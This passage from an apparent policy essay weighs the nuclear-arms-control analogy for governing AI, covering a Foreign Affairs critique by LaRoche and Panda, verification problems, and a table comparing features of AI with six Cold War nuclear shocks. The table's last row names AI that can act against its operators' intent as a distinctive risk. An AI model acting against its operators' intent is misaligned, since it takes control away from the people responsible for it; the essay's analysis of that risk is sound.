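The nuclear policy scholars Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda criticised the analogy on different grounds in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026. They were answering people such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. Hatz had also found several of the differences they list in the literature, including that private companies develop AI and that no event like Hiroshima has turned fear of it into political action. LaRoche and Panda add that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than the ingredients of AI, and that AI will enter almost every part of the economy.

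They also think the analogy makes the nuclear record look better than it was. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs largely because of the cost, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

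Most of these differences concern whether governments can control AI, which is a separate question from how AI affects deterrence, although arms control can influence deterrence. Treaties partly determined the outcome for missile defence, and satellites made those treaties possible by letting each side check the other's compliance. If limits on military software are much harder to check, a forecast for AI shouldn't assume that rivals will negotiate an equivalent of the ABM Treaty once they become alarmed.

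LaRoche and Panda conclude that AI is unlike any earlier technology and needs its own system of control. The differences they describe support the second claim better than the first. Panda acknowledged in his newsletter the same month that verification is one area where nuclear experience helps. In a later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) said that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international frameworks.

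### Seven features and six shocks

The table shows which of the six shocks shared each feature of AI. The last column gives each feature's effect on a forecast based on those shocks.

| Feature of AI | ICBM | Submarine missiles | Missile defence | MIRV | Battlefield weapons | Flexible response | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on what leaders see and judge | Partly, by cutting decision time | No | No | No | No | Partly, by adding options | Can reverse the direction |
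| Enters through conventional forces | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Strengthens an old pressure and leaves no date to compare |
| Hidden from satellites | No | Yes, at sea | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Wider range, for longer |
| Improves quickly after fielding | No | No | No | No | No | No | Wider range, and slower calibration |
| No test in a real nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little by itself, but unfamiliar failures add rare, bad outcomes |
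| Companies decide on release | No | No | No | No | No | No | Wider range, and shorter leads |
| Can act against its operators' intent | No | No | No | No | Only through officers in the field | No | Different in kind, where a model can act |
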